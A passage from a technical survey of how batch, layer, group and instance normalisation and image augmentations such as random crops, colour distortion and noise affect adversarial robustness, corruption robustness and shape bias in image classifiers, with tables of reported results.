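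This agrees with the prediction, but the connection to the theorem is loose. In the theorem, the rows of the table are different examples in a batch, while in these tests they are rows of pixels in a single image. The tests also compare kinds of noise only on networks that use batch normalisation, and any network might find noise that follows an image's own patterns easier to tolerate. Attributing the difference to normalisation would require repeating the tests on matching networks without it. Galloway and colleagues compared networks with and without batch normalisation, though not with these kinds of noise, and found that the normalised ones were less accurate under attack.

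## Experiments that add or remove normalisation

Galloway and colleagues directly tested whether normalisation reduces robustness by training the same networks with and without it, then attacking both versions. They mainly used VGG networks, a convolutional design that predates batch normalisation and can train without it at moderate depth. They also used a WideResNet, a wider relative of ResNet-50. For its unnormalised version, they used Fixup, a way of choosing the initial weights that makes most normalisation layers unnecessary, and kept only one such layer.

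Their main attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters an image in a series of small steps. Each step raises the network's loss, and the total change stays within a limit. They took 20 steps and let each pixel value change by at most about 4 out of 255 on SVHN and about 2 out of 255 on CIFAR-10. In a separate test, they added random Gaussian noise to the images.

| Network and data | Clean accuracy, without → with batch normalisation | With random noise | Under PGD |
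|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 8 layers, SVHN | 92.6% → 94.5% | 83.6% → 78.1% | 27.1% → 10% |
| VGG, 8 layers, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% → 88.7% | 79% → 73% | 52.9% → 35.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% → 95.9% | 69% → 58% | 20.3% → 14.9% |

In every row, batch normalisation raised clean accuracy by one or two points and lowered accuracy under attack by 5 to 17 points. On ImageNet, it also lowered top-5 accuracy under attack (how often the right class is among the network's five highest-ranked) by 8.5 to 11 points across four pairs of pretrained VGG networks. With random noise, however, the 16-layer network with batch normalisation scored 65.4%, against 60.7% for the one without it.

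Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, repeated the comparison on nine pairs of networks with four attacks each. Batch normalisation raised clean accuracy in all nine pairs and lowered accuracy under attack in all 36 comparisons. On ImageNet, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy on clean images from 71.60% to 76.54% and lowered its accuracy under an $\ell_2$ attack from 28.00% to 19.50%. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding changes were from 92.15% to 95.60% and from 29.24% to 9.15%.

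An $\ell_2$ attack limits the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The limit here was 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1. If the change is spread evenly, each value can move by about one step out of 255 in a CIFAR-10 image, and by about a sixth of a step in a full-sized ImageNet image.

### Layer, group and instance normalisation

Benz and colleagues also tested the three methods that compute their statistics within a single image. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack.

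| Normalisation | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.60% / 28.00% | 92.15% / 29.24% | 91.89% / 34.02% |
| Batch | 76.54% / 19.50% | 95.60% / 9.15% | 93.70% / 28.61% |
| Layer | 71.08% / 17.38% | 90.37% / 7.24% | 92.51% / 28.92% |
| Group | 74.69% / 20.34% | 92.61% / 6.43% | 92.83% / 26.73% |
| Instance | 67.97% / 13.65% | 93.40% / 10.80% | 90.73% / 13.44% |

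They tested seven combinations of network and data set, and every normalisation method lowered accuracy under attack in all seven. Clean accuracy fell less consistently, in two combinations with layer normalisation and four with instance normalisation. On ImageNet, instance normalisation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 3.6 points on clean images and 14.4 points under attack.

In these cases, the network became both less accurate and much easier to attack. This doesn't fit a simple trade-off in which networks lose robustness only because they learn more useful cues. Benz and colleagues suspect that instance normalisation discards style, such as overall colour. Colour is probably a robust cue, because an attacker would need large pixel changes to alter it. They did not test this explanation separately.

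Transformers, the main alternative to convolutional networks, normally use layer normalisation. The layer-normalisation results above come only from VGG and ResNet, which are convolutional, so at most they justify running the same test on transformers.

### Whether the comparisons were fair

Batch normalisation lets a network train at a higher learning rate, so a comparison at one shared rate may put one network at a disadvantage. Galloway and colleagues first used the same rate, 0.01, for both. They then trained a second set of VGG networks on CIFAR-10 for up to 350 epochs, with an initial rate of 0.1 for the normalised networks and 0.01 for the unnormalised ones. With 8 layers, accuracy under PGD attack was still higher without batch normalisation (55.6%) than with it (40.6%). With 13 layers, the figures were 40.3% without it and 28.5% with it.

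Their figures also allow a comparison at nearly equal clean accuracy. The unnormalised 11-layer network and the normalised 8-layer network both classified about 90.4% of clean images correctly, but under attack the first got 53.7% right and the second only 40.6%. At slightly higher clean accuracy, the unnormalised network no longer had an advantage. The unnormalised 13-layer network had 91.7% clean accuracy and 40.3% under attack, while the normalised 11-layer network had 91.2% and 43.8%. Going from 11 to 13 layers without normalisation lowered robustness about as much as adding normalisation did. Batch normalisation clearly lowers robustness in a network of fixed depth, but adding layers can also raise accuracy while lowering robustness.

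Benz and colleagues trained their VGG networks on the small data sets for 300 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs at 0.1. Normalised networks usually learn faster, so those without normalisation may have made less progress in the same number of epochs. But these schedules are long enough that unfinished training is unlikely to explain gaps of 10 or 20 points.

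The choice of attack can reverse the result. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once, at the original image, and changes every pixel by the full permitted amount in a single step. With that amount set to 4/255, Benz and colleagues found that batch normalisation raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM from 23.3% to 51.3% for VGG-16 and from 28.2% to 38.1% for ResNet-50. A single large step works only if the gradient keeps roughly the same direction throughout the step. In normalised networks the direction changes quickly, so the large step often misses an error that many small steps would find.

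Anyone testing only with FGSM would therefore have concluded that batch normalisation improves robustness. Twenty steps seem to be enough to avoid this problem. When Galloway and colleagues used 40 smaller steps to attack a normalised 16-layer network, accuracy fell only from 28.9% to 28.5%. They did not intend their tests as a formal security evaluation, and a stronger attack could lower all these figures. But the FGSM result suggests that weak attacks overstate the robustness of normalised networks in particular, which would make the true gap between normalised and unnormalised networks larger than the measured one.

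### Weight decay as a substitute

Earlier work suggested that networks become easier to attack as images get larger, because an attacker who can change each pixel by a fixed amount has more pixels to change. Galloway and colleagues argued that this depends on how the network is regularised. They enlarged the MNIST digits from 28 pixels wide to 56, 84 and 112, which adds pixels but no information.

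A linear classifier had 53.9% accuracy under attack on images at their original size of 28 pixels. At 56 pixels, its accuracy under attack fell to about 18%. Adding weight decay at 56 pixels brought it back to 98% of the original figure, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. At 112 pixels, with stronger weight decay, accuracy under attack was the same as at 28 pixels.

They then trained a small fully connected network on the 56-pixel digits, with or without batch normalisation in one of its two hidden layers:

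| Batch normalisation | Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 98.2% | 53.2% |
| Yes | No | 98.2% | 8.6% |
| No | Yes | 97.6% | 87.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 96.2% | 66.2% |

Normalising a single layer removed most of the network's robustness without improving its accuracy. Weight decay helped both networks, but the one without batch normalisation was more accurate and more robust. Rescaling cancels the effect of weight decay in a normalised layer, but most layers here were not normalised, so weight decay could still limit them.

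These experiments used digits and very small networks. Benz and colleagues trained their SVHN and CIFAR-10 networks with weight decay of 0.0005, both with and without normalisation, and batch normalisation still reduced robustness. Ordinary amounts of weight decay therefore do not prevent the loss of robustness on photographs. Galloway and colleagues used much larger values for their digits, 0.01 and above, and did not report the same experiment on photographs.

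### Noise, fog and contrast

Batch normalisation has a less consistent effect on robustness to corruptions than to attacks. Galloway and colleagues tested three pairs of networks, with and without it, on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 19 kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 test images at five strengths. Every normalised network made more errors on every kind of noise at every strength. On Gaussian noise, for example, the 13-layer VGG network's accuracy fell from 64.5% to 43.6%. But averaged over all 19 corruptions, batch normalisation added only 1.6 to 2.0 points of error, because it made little difference to most of the others and sometimes helped. It raised the WideResNet's accuracy by 4.9 points on reduced contrast and 2.8 on snow, but lowered the 8-layer VGG network's accuracy by 4.4 points on reduced contrast.

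Normalisation likewise reduced the accuracy of Benz and colleagues' VGG-16 networks on noisy images, but raised it on images with fog or low contrast. Adversarial training instead improves accuracy on noisy images and reduces it on images with fog or low contrast. Because adversarially trained networks rely mainly on robust features, Benz and colleagues infer that noise mostly damages non-robust features, while fog and low contrast mostly damage robust ones. On this reading, normalised networks do badly on noise because they depend more on non-robust features.

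Instance normalisation largely cancels a change of contrast by construction. This is a simpler explanation for its especially good results on low-contrast images than the one given by Benz and colleagues, who take them as a sign that this network depends least on robust features. Suppose a channel has the values 2, 4 and 6 at three positions, and lower contrast turns them into 3, 4 and 5. The mean is still 4 and the standard deviation has halved, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same three numbers in both cases. The network's accuracy on low-contrast images is therefore weak evidence of which cues it has learned.

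Galloway and colleagues offer another interpretation, that batch normalisation strengthens the network's preference for texture. Noise disrupts fine texture across the whole image, whereas snow and contrast changes leave much of it intact. They did not measure shape bias.

### Do normalised networks learn more non-robust features?

Accuracy under attack depends both on how much a network has learned and on how fragile its cues are. To separate the two, Benz and colleagues introduced a measure called local input gradient similarity. The gradient of the loss $\ell$ with respect to the image shows which small change would raise the loss fastest. The measure compares this direction before and after adding a little random noise $\nu$ to the image:

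$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\nabla \ell(x,y)\cdot\nabla \ell(x+\nu,y)}{\lVert\nabla \ell(x,y)\rVert\;\lVert\nabla \ell(x+\nu,y)\rVert}\right]$$

If the gradient is $(3,4)$ at the original image and $(4,3)$ at the noisy one, the similarity is $24/25$, or 0.96. If the noisy image's gradient is instead $(4,-3)$, the similarity is 0. A value near 1 means the loss is almost linear around the image.

All four kinds of normalisation lowered this similarity on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while it stayed close to 1 in adversarially trained networks. When Benz and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewarded high similarity, accuracy under attack rose a lot and clean accuracy changed little. Network width and depth, the optimiser, weight decay and the learning rate had small effects on the final similarity.

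Skip connections also make training more stable, but they had little lasting effect on similarity. Fixup gave about the same clean accuracy as batch normalisation, with higher similarity. So easier training does not by itself make the gradient less stable.

The similarity measure supports the link between normalisation and sensitivity, but it is weak evidence about which cues a network uses, because it would fall either if the network switched to non-robust features or if the normalisation layers amplified small changes in the features it already used. More direct evidence comes from artificial training sets that control which cues are available.

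One of these sets used the method of Ilyas and colleagues, in which only non-robust features match the label. A ResNet-18 with batch normalisation began to learn from it after about 25 epochs. Without batch normalisation, the same network's accuracy never rose above 10%, which is chance level for ten classes.

In a second set, the two kinds of feature conflicted. An image labelled "cat" might have the robust features of a deer and the faint, non-robust patterns of a cat. A network could fit this set by learning that deer shapes mean "cat" or that cat patterns do. On an ordinary photograph of a deer, the first rule gives "cat" and the second gives "deer", so ordinary test images show which rule the network has learned.

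With batch normalisation, about 80% of the answers followed the robust features within the first few epochs. That share then fell sharply, and the non-robust features eventually had more influence. Without batch normalisation, the network followed the robust features throughout.

This is the best evidence that batch normalisation changes which cues a network uses, though there are two reasons for caution. Benz and colleagues took the non-robust patterns from a ResNet-50, a design that normally includes batch normalisation, so the patterns may be particularly easy for normalised networks to learn. They also trained both networks with the same settings, and the unnormalised one might have learned the first set at a different learning rate. This second objection applies less to the second set, where the unnormalised network did learn, but from the robust features.

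In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, gradient similarity fell as training went on, which agrees with the finding that networks learn robust features first. A longer schedule might therefore add accuracy mainly through non-robust features. This is an inference from curves within single training runs, since Benz and colleagues did not compare complete schedules of different lengths.

### Stored statistics that no longer fit

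Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, proposed a different cause. An attack shifts the values inside the network, so the statistics stored from clean training images no longer fit them.

If a channel has a stored mean of 6 and a stored standard deviation of 2, a value of 8 is normalised to 1. An attack that raises this channel by 1 in every image turns the 8 into a 9, which is normalised to 1.5. If the network instead recomputed the mean from the attacked batch, it would subtract 7 and get 1 again. Recomputing the mean removes any shift that all the images in the batch share.

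Awais and colleagues tested this by replacing the stored statistics with those of the test batch, usually 128 images, without retraining. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20's accuracy under PGD rose from 23.1% to 46.6%, while its clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18's accuracy under attack rose from 4.4% to 19.0%. The gain for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 was much smaller, from 53.7% to 57.6%.

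They also trained networks that store no statistics. Accuracy under PGD was 30.1% with layer normalisation and 29.0% with no normalisation, against 23.8% with batch normalisation. These results are weak support for their account, because the network without normalisation is a poor baseline. It could not train at a learning rate of 0.1, so they used 0.01, and it reached only 82.9% clean accuracy, against 92.1% with batch normalisation. In the experiments of Benz and colleagues, where the unnormalised networks were much more accurate, layer, group and instance normalisation all reduced robustness. None of these three methods uses stored statistics, so ill-fitting statistics cannot be the cause in those networks.

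Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, tested more directly whether outdated statistics cause the vulnerability. They passed attacked CIFAR-10 images through a normally trained ResNet-20 and let only the stored means and variances adjust. If outdated statistics were the cause, this should have raised accuracy under attack, but accuracy was 0.2% before the update and between 0.1% and 0.4% after it.

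The result was the same when the attack was limited to changes smaller than 8 steps out of 255, where a small improvement would have been easier to detect than in the low figures at 8 steps. The loss on attacked images also barely changed. Walter and colleagues measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks.

A difference in method may explain the two experiments' results. Awais and colleagues recomputed the statistics from the batch being tested, so the network's output for each image depended on the other images in the batch. If the attacker prepares the images for a network with stored statistics, recomputing the statistics changes the network after the attack, and this alone may weaken the attack. Walter and colleagues fixed the new statistics and then attacked the updated network. Their result is better evidence about an attacker who knows the network,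 and it is strong evidence against stored statistics being the main cause of adversarial vulnerability.

The same account is more plausible for fog, blur and other damage that doesn't adapt to the network. Benz and colleagues cite two studies from 2020 and 2021, one of them their own, which found that recomputing the statistics on corrupted images can improve accuracy. This requires no labels or further training of the weights, but it does require a reasonably large batch of test images with the same kind of damage, because a shift that affects only one image hardly changes the batch mean. Awais and colleagues found that the accuracy of a batch-normalised network fell towards zero when test batches were small.

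Awais and colleagues also designed a replacement, RobustNorm, which subtracts the mean and divides by a power, usually 0.2, of the range between the largest and smallest values in the batch. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 under PGD from 4.4% to 20.5% and lowered its accuracy on clean images by 1.3 points. RobustNorm also amplifies small changes far less than batch normalisation does, so this result does not show that stored statistics are the problem. If a channel has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a range of 0.06, batch normalisation multiplies small changes by 100, while RobustNorm multiplies them by only about 1.8 (before any learned scale). A version of RobustNorm that kept the stored mean did nearly as well under PGD, with 18.7% accuracy.

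### Normalisation in adversarial training

If batch normalisation harms robustness by making non-robust features easier to learn, it should do little harm when training penalises those features. Consistent with this, Benz and colleagues found that batch normalisation affected neither gradient similarity nor accuracy under attack in a ResNet-18 trained only on attacked CIFAR-10 images. Amplification could still be the cause in ordinary training, because adversarial training could also reduce the scale of the network's normalisation layers.

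*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Training at Scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2020) found on ImageNet that batch normalisation may prevent strong robustness when a network is trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images. The two kinds of image produce different means and variances inside the network, and a single set of stored statistics fits neither well. Xie and Yuille addressed this by using separate normalisation layers for each kind, but at test time nobody knows which kind a given image is.

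In *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) removed the batch normalisation layers from a ResNet-50. They trained on clean and attacked ImageNet images, weighted equally, and the attacks could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. With batch normalisation, the network's accuracy was 59.28% on clean images and 13.57% under the PGD attack. Without it, their version, NoFrost, reached 74.06% and 23.56%. Its clean accuracy was only 2 points below that of ordinary training.

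The improvement in robustness is smaller under stronger attacks. For the smaller ResNet-26, NoFrost raised clean accuracy from 52.65% to 70.13%, but accuracy under AutoAttack only from 3.78% to 5.04%. The main benefit for that network was recovering clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. Besides removing batch normalisation, NoFrost uses a normaliser-free ResNet, which standardises the weights of each layer instead of the values passing through it. The experiment therefore shows that a well-designed network can do without batch normalisation in this setting, but not that removing the layers from an ordinary ResNet would have the same effect.

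Walter and colleagues tested how much normalisation layers can contribute to robustness. They took a normally trained ResNet-20, froze everything except the layers' learned scales and shifts, which make up 0.15% of the parameters, and trained those on attacked images. The layers' stored statistics also adjusted during this training. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.2% to 29.5%, compared with 41.6% for a network trained adversarially from the start. Clean accuracy fell from about 96% to 70%.

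The scales mostly became smaller, which suggests that the network turned off some of its fragile features. When Walter and colleagues trained the same layers on top of random, untrained filters, accuracy under attack was only 2%. Ordinary training with batch normalisation had therefore produced some features that could support a moderately robust classifier, even though the original network had almost no robustness. *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 workshop paper by Zeise and Vlaar, studies the same interaction by applying adversarial training to only part of a network and varying how the normalisation layers train.

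### Changing how normalisation works

Other recent work keeps batch normalisation and modifies it. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) limits the spectral norm of each convolutional layer, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs. Tightening this limit raised the spectral norm of the batch normalisation layers, which restored some of the amplification lost in the convolutional layers. Limiting both types of layer together increased robustness without reducing accuracy. Trained networks therefore do amplify signals through normalisation, though by far less than in the theoretical worst case that Soleymani and colleagues constructed.

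*Admissibility of Stein Shrinkage for Batch Normalization* (Ivolgina, Fletcher and Vemuri, 2025) instead tries to estimate the batch statistics more accurately. The method pulls the estimated channel means slightly towards zero and adjusts the variances using information from all channels, which reduces the total error of the estimates. The paper reports better results than standard batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, with and without attacks. However, its proof treats an attack as zero-mean random noise independent of the data. A real attacker computes the change to each image from the image and the network, and can push a channel in one direction across the whole batch.

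*On the Importance of Gaussianizing Representations* (2025) also aims to make networks resist random noise, by adding a step that makes the normalised values follow a bell curve more closely. Noise injected at one layer of a trained network caused a smaller relative error at later layers than with ordinary batch normalisation. That measurement concerns noise inside the network, and the FGSM results show that a network can withstand one kind of change and still fail under a more targeted one.

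## Experiments that change one augmentation at a time

Researchers can switch an augmentation on or off while keeping the network and data set the same. Hermann and colleagues did this on ImageNet. Their experiment is the closest direct test of whether augmentations that raise accuracy also change which cues a network uses. They trained each network on ordinary photographs, then measured its shape bias on uncropped cue-conflict images.

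They also checked whether convolutional networks are bad at learning shape. They trained ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and much shallower network, on images with two conflicting cues, using either cue as the correct label. In one set, each image was a large letter made of small copies of another letter. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. The preference for texture therefore seems to come from training on ImageNet, and augmentation is part of that training.

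### Random crops

Hermann and colleagues trained four architectures with centre crops and with the standard random crops. Each cell gives the centre-crop figure, then the random-crop figure.

| Network | Accuracy | Shape bias | Shape match | Texture match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 50.7% → 56.4% | 37.5% → 28.2% | 19.3% → 16.4% | 32.1% → 41.8% |
| VGG-16 | 62.5% → 71.8% | 15.8% → 11.2% | 10.7% → 7.6% | 57.1% → 60.1% |
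| ResNet-50 | 70.7% → 76.6% | 28.4% → 19.5% | 16.3% → 11.7% | 41.1% → 48.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 77.3% → 80.3% | 27.9% → 23.1% | 19.8% → 15.1% | 51.2% → 50.2% |

Random crops raised accuracy by 3 to 9 points in every network and lowered shape bias by 5 to 9 points. The networks gave fewer shape answers in all four cases, so extra texture answers alone don't explain the fall in shape bias.

The proposed explanation is that random crops cut up an object's outline but leave its texture intact. ImageNet photographs often show one large object near the centre. One random crop of a dog may contain its head, the next its legs and the next only part of its back, so the outline keeps changing while the fur looks much the same. This makes shape a less reliable guide to the label than texture. A centre crop usually keeps most of the outline.

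If this is right, larger crops should reduce shape bias less. Hermann and colleagues raised the minimum crop area for ResNet-50 from the usual 8% of the image to 16%, 32%, 48% and 64%. At 64%, the average crop covers 82% of the image. As the minimum area increased, shape bias rose and accuracy fell.

Training time does not explain the difference either. The random-crop version of Inception-ResNet v2 reached its best accuracy after 122 epochs and the centre-crop version after 58, but the centre-crop version gave more shape answers at every stage of training.

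The explanation is not fully settled, because random cropping also changes scale. Once resized to full size, a crop that covers a quarter of the image doubles the width and height of everything in it, so textures appear larger in training than in the uncropped test images. Hermann and colleagues did not separate this effect from the effect of cutting outlines.

### Colour, blur and noise

Other augmentations had the opposite effect on shape bias. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with each of them separately, using both kinds of crop. They included Cutout, which blanks out a random square, and Sobel filtering, which turns a photograph into an image of its edges.

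| Added augmentation | Accuracy, random crops | Shape bias, random crops | Accuracy, centre crops | Shape bias, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 19.5% | 69.7% | 25.2% |
| Quarter-turn rotations | 75.7% | 19.4% | 70.7% | 19.1% |
| Cutout | 76.9% | 21.4% | 71.5% | 20.3% |
| Sobel filtering | 71.2% | 24.8% | 52.4% | 25.1% |
| Gaussian blur | 75.8% | 25.2% | 68.6% | 29.6% |
| Colour distortion | 76.9% | 25.8% | 69.9% | 33.3% |
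| Gaussian noise | 75.6% | 30.7% | 67.7% | 42.2% |

(The centre-crop networks in this table trained without mirror flips, so their baseline differs slightly from the one above.)

Colour distortion raised both accuracy and shape bias, so not every accuracy gain from augmentation reduces shape bias. With random crops, shape answers rose from 11.7% to 15.3% and texture answers fell from 48.4% to 44.2%. Blur and noise also raised shape bias but lowered accuracy by about one point. The paper gives identical shape and texture figures for noise alone and for colour distortion combined with blur, which may be a copying error, so the exact effect of noise with random crops is uncertain. The effect with centre crops is in the same direction and larger.

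Cutout behaved like cropping when the network trained on centre crops, raising accuracy by 1.8 points and lowering shape bias by 4.9. This fits the explanation based on outlines, since a blank square also hides part of the object. With random crops, which already hide parts of the object, cutout raised shape bias slightly. How an augmentation affects the cues a network uses therefore depends on the rest of the training recipe.

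### Combining the augmentations

The effects of these augmentations add up. In the next table, each row keeps the changes from the rows above it. "Stronger augmentation" means applying the operations to 75% of the images instead of 50%. The last row uses the 270-epoch schedule. Stylized ImageNet is a test set repainted in the same way as Geirhos and colleagues' training images.

| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | Stylized ImageNet |
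|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% | 7.7% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% | 9.9% |
| + Gaussian blur | 30.7% | 76.8% | 29.0% | 11.1% |
| + Gaussian noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
| + minimum crop of 64% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% | 14.5% |
| + stronger augmentation | 55.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% | 15.1% |
| + longer training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% | 14.9% |

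From the top of the table to the bottom, shape bias more than triples, accuracy on photographs falls by 5.5 points, and accuracy on sketches rises by 8.1 points. Read this way, the table suggests that increasing a network's shape bias lowers its accuracy but makes it more robust to distribution shift.

Colour distortion alone accounted for 5.7 of the 8.1 points gained on sketches, without lowering ImageNet accuracy. The last three changes raised shape bias from 36.1% to 62.2% and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 4.8 points, but added only 0.7 points on sketches. Much of the improvement on sketches may therefore have little to do with shape. Sketches are mostly black and white, and colour distortion sometimes removes all colour from a training image, so the network learns to classify images without it.

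The row for milder cropping is the most direct evidence here on how aggressive crops affect robustness. Raising the minimum crop to 64% lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on photographs but raised it by 1.1 on sketches and 1.9 on stylized images. Aggressive cropping thus seems to trade some robustness to changes of style for accuracy on photographs, but the loss is small.

A network can have a higher shape bias without being less accurate. Hermann and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained with labels on the random crops, colour distortion and blur used in SimCLR, a method for learning from unlabelled images. This network had a shape bias of 40.4% and an accuracy of 76.3%, compared with 21.9% and 75.8% for a standard network. It was also trained for much longer, at 1,000 epochs, so augmentation may not explain the whole difference. Across 16 architectures trained alike, the more accurate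 networks also tended to have a higher shape bias.

### Learning rate and weight decay

Hermann and colleagues found that optimiser settings also affect shape bias. They trained ResNet-50 on 16 broad categories with 1,000 images each, for 40,000 steps of 256 images, or 640 passes through the data. They tried a grid of learning rates and weight decays, ran each combination three times and excluded those below 70% accuracy.

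Networks trained with higher values of both settings gave more shape answers. They gave the most shape answers at the highest learning rate that still allowed reliable training, and the most texture answers at the lowest rate tested. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the noisier steps at a high learning rate may act like adding noise to the images, but they did not test this.

They describe the result as a trade-off similar to the one for augmentation, because the settings with the best accuracy were not those with the highest shape bias. This trade-off seems milder, however, because accuracy depended mostly on the product of learning rate and weight decay and hardly at all on the learning rate itself. A rate of 0.1 with a weight decay of 0.0001 has the same product as a rate of 0.01 with a weight decay of 0.001, so an engineer could probably choose the higher rate and get more shape answers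 while losing little accuracy.

### How far the measure can be trusted

These experiments show that augmentation changes shape bias, at least where the effect is large. Small differences are less certain, because two networks trained in the same way can give different results. In *BiasBed*, Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022) trained a standard ResNet-50 ten times. Its accuracy averaged 22.2% on cue-conflict images, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, and 22.6% on images reduced to edges, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. They warn that comparisons based on single runs can produce the wrong ranking. The crop effect is too large to be explained by this variation, especially since it appeared in all four architectures, but the change from 19.5% to 21.4% with cutout could be due to it.

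The software that makes these images uses features from networks trained on ImageNet, so the test is not independent of the networks it measures. People asked to name the texture in the images were right only 14.2% of the time, against 6.25% for guessing, so the "texture" that networks recognise may not be quite what people mean by the word.

Newer tests give lower estimates of texture use. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives a standard ResNet-50 a texture preference of 0.49 on a revised set of images, compared with 0.77 on the original set. Its comparisons of training methods start from a network trained with random cropping, so they cannot isolate the effect of cropping. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) suppresses one type of cue at a time and argues that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, and that modern training methods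 reduce this reliance. If so, cropping may make networks rely more on small parts of any kind, such as an ear or a patch of fur, than on the whole outline. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly replicated the crop comparison.

To find out whether using texture causes errors, researchers need to change shape bias and robustness separately.

### More shape bias without more robustness

Geirhos and colleagues found that training networks on stylized images raised both shape bias and robustness to most corruptions, and many researchers concluded that the shape bias caused the robustness. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues tested this in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) by training networks on edge maps, which keep outlines but remove texture.

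The experiments used 20 ImageNet classes and an 18-layer ResNet. Most networks trained for 75 epochs on altered images and then for 75 more on a mixture that included ordinary photographs. All reached about 87% accuracy on clean images. The table gives the networks' answers on 100 cue-conflict images, the shape bias these answers imply, and the networks' average accuracy over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C.

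| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

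Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers and slightly reduced robustness. Training on the blended images gave the best robustness but fairly few shape answers. Every network trained on any kind of stylized image was more robust than the two trained without them. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles improves robustness, and that the rise in shape bias is a by-product.

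They rank networks by the number of shape answers, not by shape bias. Training on edge maps produced more shape answers than training on stylized photographs but a lower shape bias, because the network trained on stylized photographs gave almost no texture answers. A test with scrambled images supports their view that training on edge maps makes networks use outlines more. When they cut each image into a grid of 16 pieces and shuffled the pieces, the standard network got 67.2% right, compared with 38.5% for the network trained on stylized photographs and 34.1% for the one trained on edge maps. Neither the number of shape answers nor shape bias predicts robustness well in these networks.

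The training may have favoured stylized photographs, because in the second stage errors on edge maps counted only a hundredth as much as errors on ordinary photographs, while errors on stylized photographs counted in full. The edge maps may have had too little weight to make the network more robust. They still had enough influence to leave a strong preference for shape, but that preference did not improve robustness.

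The result also held in a ResNet-50, where training on stylized photographs raised accuracy on corrupted images from 58.0% to 78.2%. Training on edge maps beforehand raised the number of shape answers further, from 141 to 209 out of 400, but lowered accuracy on corrupted images to 72.3%. Mummadi and colleagues found the same pattern in two other architectures and with 200 classes.

They also found that a standard network already contains features that could make it more robust. They froze its filters and retrained only the scales and shifts of its normalisation layers on blurred images, and accuracy on blurred test images rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. Doing the same with stylized images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400. Hermann and colleagues similarly found that a linear classifier applied to the output of AlexNet's convolutional layers could identify the shape in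 77.9% of conflict images and the texture in 65.6%, although the network's own answers matched the texture more often. Augmentation may therefore work partly by changing how much weight a network gives to features it would learn anyway.

In *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) trained a separate ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes with each of 39 augmentations. They tested each network on five sets of images with a changed style, such as sketches and silhouettes, and twelve sets with noise, blur or other damage. Networks with higher shape bias usually did better on the changed styles and worse on the damaged images. The better results on changed styles are partly expected, because the researchers calculated shape bias from one of the five style sets, the cue-conflict set. That doesn't explain the worse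 results on damaged images, which are further evidence against treating shape bias as a general sign of robustness.

Several augmentations improved every measure. Shifting images sideways, for example, raised clean accuracy from 89.1% to 92.2%, accuracy on damaged images from 43.0% to 46.8% and accuracy on changed styles from 28.9% to 33.2%. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because each augmented training set was twice the size of the original and the number of epochs was the same, so the augmented networks had about twice as many training steps. The extra steps did not guarantee an improvement, though, since a wavy distortion of the images lowered average robustness by 3.5 points.

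### Why noise augmentation fails in fog

The same change in training can make a network more robust to some image corruptions and less robust to others. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) compared three ResNet-50 networks, all trained with flips and crops. One was a standard model, one was trained on images with added Gaussian noise, and one was trained with AutoAugment, an automatically selected mixture of image transformations.

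| Test images | Standard | Noise augmentation | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 58.0% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 50.7% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 65.3% |
| Reduced contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 56.6% |
| Zoom blur | 36.6% | 36.5% | 34.0% |
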